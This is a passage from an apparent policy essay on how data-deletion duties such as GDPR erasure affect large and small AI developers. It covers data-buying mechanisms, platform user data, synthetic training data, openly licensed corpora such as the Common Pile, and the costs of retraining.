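| Rising price; users can foresee each other's choices | 1,987 |
| A personal price for each user, based on full knowledge of their preferences | 1,976 |
| One fixed price for everyone | 1,520 |
| Users delete everything | 1,329 |
| The company keeps everything and fully compensates each user | 1,106 |
| The company keeps everything and pays nothing | about 950 |

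The top three are practically equal, so the company loses almost nothing by not knowing its users' preferences. It loses more when users offer more data than it wants. In a test where the company wanted only about 80% of the data, the simple rising offer achieved 61% of the benefit of personal prices. The company had to turn down some of the data in the final round, but could not tell which users would gain most from deleting theirs.

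The cost of retraining creates another difficulty. In this model, the company avoids retraining only if no user deletes any data. So once it has bought its target amount, it keeps raising the price, but buys the remaining data only if every user agrees to sell. This might work with the ten users in the main simulations, but with a million users, someone would almost certainly refuse, and others might hold out for a higher price.

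The results cannot show which developers would benefit, because Han and colleagues simulated a single company and designed the scheme for mobile network operators, which know their customers. They also count payments as transfers that leave the total benefit unchanged, so a mechanism can score well even if a small company could not afford the payments. In Europe, a user who accepts payment could still have the right to request erasure later, so the company might not be buying permanent permission.

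### Companies' own user data

A platform with many users can ask for permission to use their data when they sign up, at almost no extra cost per person. Data linked to an account is also easier to delete than unlabelled web text. The platform then receives deletion requests from these users, but a large company can absorb them more easily than a small one. If 1% of a platform's 100 million users withdraw each year, it can plan for the loss, whereas a start-up with 20 business customers might lose a fifth of its data when one of them leaves.

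Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, describes a loop in which a service uses data from its users to improve, which attracts more users. Users may then stay with an established service even if a better one appears. But this advantage has limits, since some platforms gain less from each additional user and others lose their users all at once. Ribera Martínez opposes blanket bans on combining data from different services, because language models depend on it, and would instead allow it if companies use privacy-preserving techniques that meet measurable standards.

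### Who gains from looser rules

Even if strict deletion duties burden small developers, looser data rules could favour large ones. The campaign group noyb makes this argument about the EU Council's text, which would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data for AI. It says Google, Meta and Microsoft could then train on data they have collected over decades, including from people who never agreed to it, while most European companies lack both comparable data and the capital to compete. Max Schrems of noyb says the change "primarily benefits the big players". The group also expects some data that European companies store on foreign services to end up with American or Chinese developers.

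The case for looser rules is that a newcomer has few users to ask for consent. If every use of personal data required consent, a platform could still ask its customers, but a start-up could not contact everyone mentioned on the web. A hypothetical example shows when each argument applies. Suppose the public web holds 100 units of useful text, a platform's stored user data adds 50, and a start-up's adds 0.1. Suppose also that users, when asked, consent to the use of 40% of their data.

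| Rule | Platform can use | Start-up can use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for all personal data, so public text is unusable | 20 | 0.04 | 500 to 1 |
| Public text without consent, users' data only with consent | 120 | 100.04 | 1.2 to 1 |
| No consent for either | 150 | 100.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The Council's text would make it easier to train on public text, which helps start-ups, and on stored user data, which helps the platforms that hold it. Many developers already train on public text on the basis of legitimate interest, so the main practical effect could be to open up stored user data, as noyb fears. But start-ups would also gain legal certainty about public text, which matters more to companies that cannot afford a long court case. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

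Abbott and Marar, of the free-market Mercatus Center, doubt that stored data matters so much. They argue that access to data is not currently a barrier to entry, because developers can scrape the web, use open datasets or buy licences. OpenAI took the lead in chatbots although Google and Meta had far more user data. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Abbott and Marar also think that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. For example, they expect a face recognition system to work better in a large American city when trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one race or sex.

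Abbott and Marar's evidence shows that companies without a large platform can enter the market, but not that the market is unconcentrated. They put ChatGPT's share of chatbot use in December 2025 at 61.3%, Gemini's at 14.6% and Microsoft Copilot's at 12.6%. These three shares alone give an HHI of about 4,100. Abbott and Marar also define a barrier to entry narrowly, as a cost that harms consumers more than intervening against it would. By that definition, a $50 million licence might not be a barrier, even if it keeps a start-up out.

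Abbott and Marar oppose rules like the GDPR that treat user data as the user's property, because these would make data scarcer and raise costs for newcomers. But their claim about market entry depends partly on developers being able to train on public text without asking permission from everyone in it. A strict deletion duty could prevent this, which would give companies with many users of their own the advantage that Abbott and Marar say they lack today.

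## Synthetic data and openly licensed text

A developer with few users and little money for licences can also train on synthetic data, which a model generates, or on text that anyone may reuse because its copyright has expired or its owner has chosen an open licence. Both sources make the developer less dependent on scraped pages and user data. But both can contain personal data, so a developer that uses them may still have deletion duties.

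### How personal data gets into synthetic text

Synthetic text comes from a generator, a model already trained on collected text. In rephrasing, the generator rewrites an existing document, for instance as questions and answers. In free generation, it receives only a topic and writes from what it learned in training. The developer then filters the output and trains a new model on the text that remains.

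Rephrasing is meant to preserve facts, including facts about living people. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes how a Dutch project turned entries from the open database Wikidata into sentences and had a language model rewrite them. One entry records that Willem-Alexander, now king of the Netherlands, holds the title Prince of Orange, and this fact goes into the training text. The project left out people without a Wikipedia page so that only well-known people were included.

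With free generation, the generator may reproduce details it has memorised or invent false statements about real people.

Most experiments with synthetic data measure quality, not leaks of personal data. *It's All Training* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about leaks. Researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities built SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion synthetic tokens based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and trained models on nothing else. They asked their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, about 600 subjects outside those articles. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus. When it answered, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the corpus. The model's knowledge therefore depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Its correct claims about other subjects may have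 come from passing mentions in those articles, from the models that generated the synthetic text, or from lucky guesses.

Rephrasing a source can also make a model remember it better. The SYNTH team produced about 100 synthetic texts from each passage. When asked about subjects in the corpus, a SYNTH model with 600 million parameters got 42% of its statements right, compared with 32% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on over 200 times as many tokens. If a passage described a private person, the same technique would probably make the model more likely to reveal that person's details.

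### Whether a deletion duty reaches the new model

The GDPR protects any information relating to an identifiable living person, no matter who or what wrote it. A synthetic paragraph about a real person is therefore personal data, even if it is false, and the right to erasure can apply to the stored copy.

To find that copy, a developer needs a record of which source each synthetic text came from. It can keep this record when it rephrases existing documents, but freely generated text may have no source document to trace. Van Oort and colleagues excluded freely generated text partly because they could not be sure where its facts came from.

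It is less clear whether a duty to delete data from the generator extends to a model trained on its output. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording, read literally, could cover such a model. If it does not, a company could use its model to generate a large dataset, delete the model, and train a successor on the dataset. Suppose the old model is worth $300 million, and the successor costs $20 million and keeps 90% of that value. The deletion order would then cost the company $50 million instead of $300 million. Universal and Sony raise a similar objection to Suno's new music models, though under copyright law.

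One argument against extending the duty is that the GDPR should not apply to the new model if it passes the EDPB's test for anonymity, whatever the generator contains. A court might also treat synthetic text without personal data like a model that its developer has anonymized, so that the earlier breach does not affect later use, but this analogy is not settled law.

An order against the generator's developer would not normally bind other companies that had trained on the generator's output. A person who wanted their data removed from those companies' models would have to contact each company. California's right to delete covers only data collected from the consumer, so a developer could also argue that it does not apply to model-written text. That argument would be weak if the generator had rephrased the consumer's own messages.

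### How much collected text synthetic data can replace

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that synthetic text works best when mixed with collected text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When trained on large amounts of data, models given one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models given only web text. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone, and training on freely generated textbooks alone was clearly worse.

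In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small model to rewrite web pages in four formats. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. The model trained on the best ordinary web dataset averaged 13.77 out of 100.

| Web pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
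|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Only the maths problems beat the web dataset when used without web text. Niklaus and colleagues found that mixtures with 60–80% synthetic text worked best, whereas Kang and colleagues recommend about 30%. Their different measures of success may explain part of the gap. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used test questions, which favour models trained on text written as questions and answers.

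Results on purely synthetic training also conflict. *It's All Training* reports that the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 16–17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested a 2025 release of SYNTH, it scored only 10.03, well below the best web dataset. The two teams used different comparison data and test formats, so it is unclear which result would hold for a larger general-purpose model.

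Commercial developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a dataset for the developer Arcee AI with more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion web tokens. DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% when trained on 40% synthetic text and 56.6% when trained on web text alone. But the company made its synthetic text by rewriting carefully selected pages, while the web text in the comparison was barely filtered, so better selection probably explains part of the gain.

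Rephrasing generally works better than free generation, but it also carries over more of the source, which is a drawback for privacy. A developer can reduce that problem by choosing sources that contain little information about individuals, such as maths textbooks.

### What became of model collapse

The early worry about synthetic data was model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Abbott and Marar cite the best-known warning, published in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. Rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in a share f of a generator's texts, the chance that it is missing from n texts is

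(1 − f)^n

If a fact appears in one text in a million, a random sample of a million texts has a 37% chance of omitting it. A new model trained only on a sample that omits the fact could not learn it or reproduce it in the text it generates.

Later work found that developers can largely avoid this by keeping collected text in the training data. *It's All Training* cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who added synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation with rephrased text, but mixtures with freely generated textbooks showed the pattern the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic data. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), models with 400 million parameters did better when trained on earlier batches of synthetic text along with the latest than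 when trained on the latest alone.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that mixing in synthetic text throughout training can leave an error that more training does not remove, and that using synthetic text only in the first stage can reduce this error. The models tested had at most 51 million parameters, and the generator that produced the synthetic text was weak by current standards, so the effect may be much smaller in commercial models.

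Synthetic text can also help a developer that has lost data to deletions. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that adding synthetic text to a training set of only 200 million real tokens improved a 300-million-parameter model's predictions of real web text. But synthetic text cannot reliably restore facts that appeared only in the deleted documents.

### What it costs to generate

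The computing needed to rephrase text can be cheap enough for small developers. Niklaus and colleagues found that using generators with more than about 1 billion parameters brought little or no benefit for most formats. They used a small open-weight model to create FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $29,000 at $2 per hour. Producing 10 trillion tokens at the same rate would cost about $600,000, compared with about $18 million at the rate of an earlier project that used a generator with 70 billion parameters.

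Finding a good method costs more than applying it. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in their experiments, but they published their results and code, so other developers need not repeat the work. Large developers can spread the cost of their own experiments over more customers, and the research computing described earlier already includes synthetic data.

Synthetic data could also make full retraining cheaper. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, training the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model on its 158 billion tokens would cost about $1,300, compared with about $290,000 for training Qwen3-0.6B on its 36 trillion tokens. The SYNTH model is not a full replacement, since it scored 4.7 points lower than Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones. If similar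 savings were possible with larger models, a strict retraining duty would be much less dangerous for small developers.

Other kinds of synthetic data still depend on strong models. The SYNTH team used a frontier model to produce training examples for its small generators. A large developer can use its own best models for this, including unreleased ones. If stricter deletion rules made it harder to train on public web text, companies that already had strong generators could keep producing data while newcomers struggled to build generators of their own. Open-weight generators limit this advantage.

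Abbott and Marar cite synthetic data as one reason that access to data need not keep newcomers out. The experiments partly support this. Small developers can use synthetic data to get more out of the text they have, but most still need collected text to start with.

### Who may train on a model's output

Contracts can stop a small developer from using the strongest models to generate synthetic data. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models. These companies can train on their own models' outputs.

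Enforcement is difficult. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a more careful approach to building a Tamil language model. Its developers let frontier models plan the work, write code and draft users' questions, but used only open-weight models to write the answers in the training conversations. An audit still found two places where text from frontier models had entered the data.

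Open-weight generators often come with fewer restrictions. Qwen3-4B-Base and Google's Gemma 4 31B both use the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026). That licence does not restrict training on outputs. Other licences set conditions. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, developers may train on the model's output, but they must give any resulting model they distribute a name beginning with "Llama". *Agaram 2.5B* mentions a text-recognition model under whose licence any model trained substantially on its output counts as a derivative.

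### Models trained on openly licensed text

The Common Pile is one of the largest attempts to replace scraped text with text that anyone may reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, public-domain books, government documents and code. EleutherAI, which took part, says in its announcement, also titled *The Common Pile v0.1*, that the work took two years and involved about a dozen institutions.

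Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens of this text. It beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama 7B, on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday situations, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licences. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 times as many tokens, was better on most tests. To train a second version on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The shortage of open text is therefore a bigger problem than its quality. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a smaller model, TinyComma 1.8B, did best among open models of its size in tests by its makers.

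Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens and covers many more languages. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used the corpus to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 23,040 H100 hours, which would cost about $46,000 at $2 per hour. The model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 52.6% and Gemma scored 59.4%, so it had learned very little of what that test measures. Langlais and colleagues say that the corpus alone is large enough only for small models.

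Adding synthetic text can narrow the gap. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines openly licensed text, government documents and synthetic data into a corpus of 211 billion tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it roughly matched one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a widely used selection of educational web pages. Nobody has shown that such a corpus is enough to train a frontier model.

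### Why an open licence does not remove personal data

An open licence, like a paid one, covers copyright but not the privacy of people described in the text. The Common Pile contains court decisions, parliamentary debates and online discussions, all of which name people. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with markers but left names and descriptions in place.

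Even simple contact details are hard to detect. Langlais and colleagues used a tool that at first identified only 55–60% of texts containing phone numbers. Custom search patterns raised this to 85%. They replaced the details they found with realistic invented ones, but an invented phone number could belong to a real person.

Old text causes fewer deletion problems. The historical books and newspapers in Common Corpus are at least 80 years old, so many of the people they mention have died, and the GDPR does not protect the dead. But a model trained mainly on such text would contain little information about the present.

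### Why developers choose these sources

The developers of these datasets mostly give reasons other than deletion duties for building them. Kandpal and colleagues wanted to avoid copyright disputes and respect authors' wishes, and EleutherAI describes openness as one of its core values. Langlais and colleagues cite the GDPR as a reason for removing contact details, but they chose their sources mainly for their copyright status. As an example of what small developers can lose, they mention GEITje, a Dutch language model whose developer withdrew it after complaints about its training data. For synthetic data, DatologyAI emphasises the shortage of good web text, while the SYNTH team wanted more control over what its models learn.

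Nguyen and colleagues come closest to naming deletion as a reason. They removed English Wikipedia biographies of living people in case anyone objected to false statements by models trained on the corpus. This would mean fewer complaints for developers to handle, but they built the corpus mainly to lower copyright risk. Deletion duties have therefore probably had little influence on these choices so far, although companies do not always publish their legal reasons.
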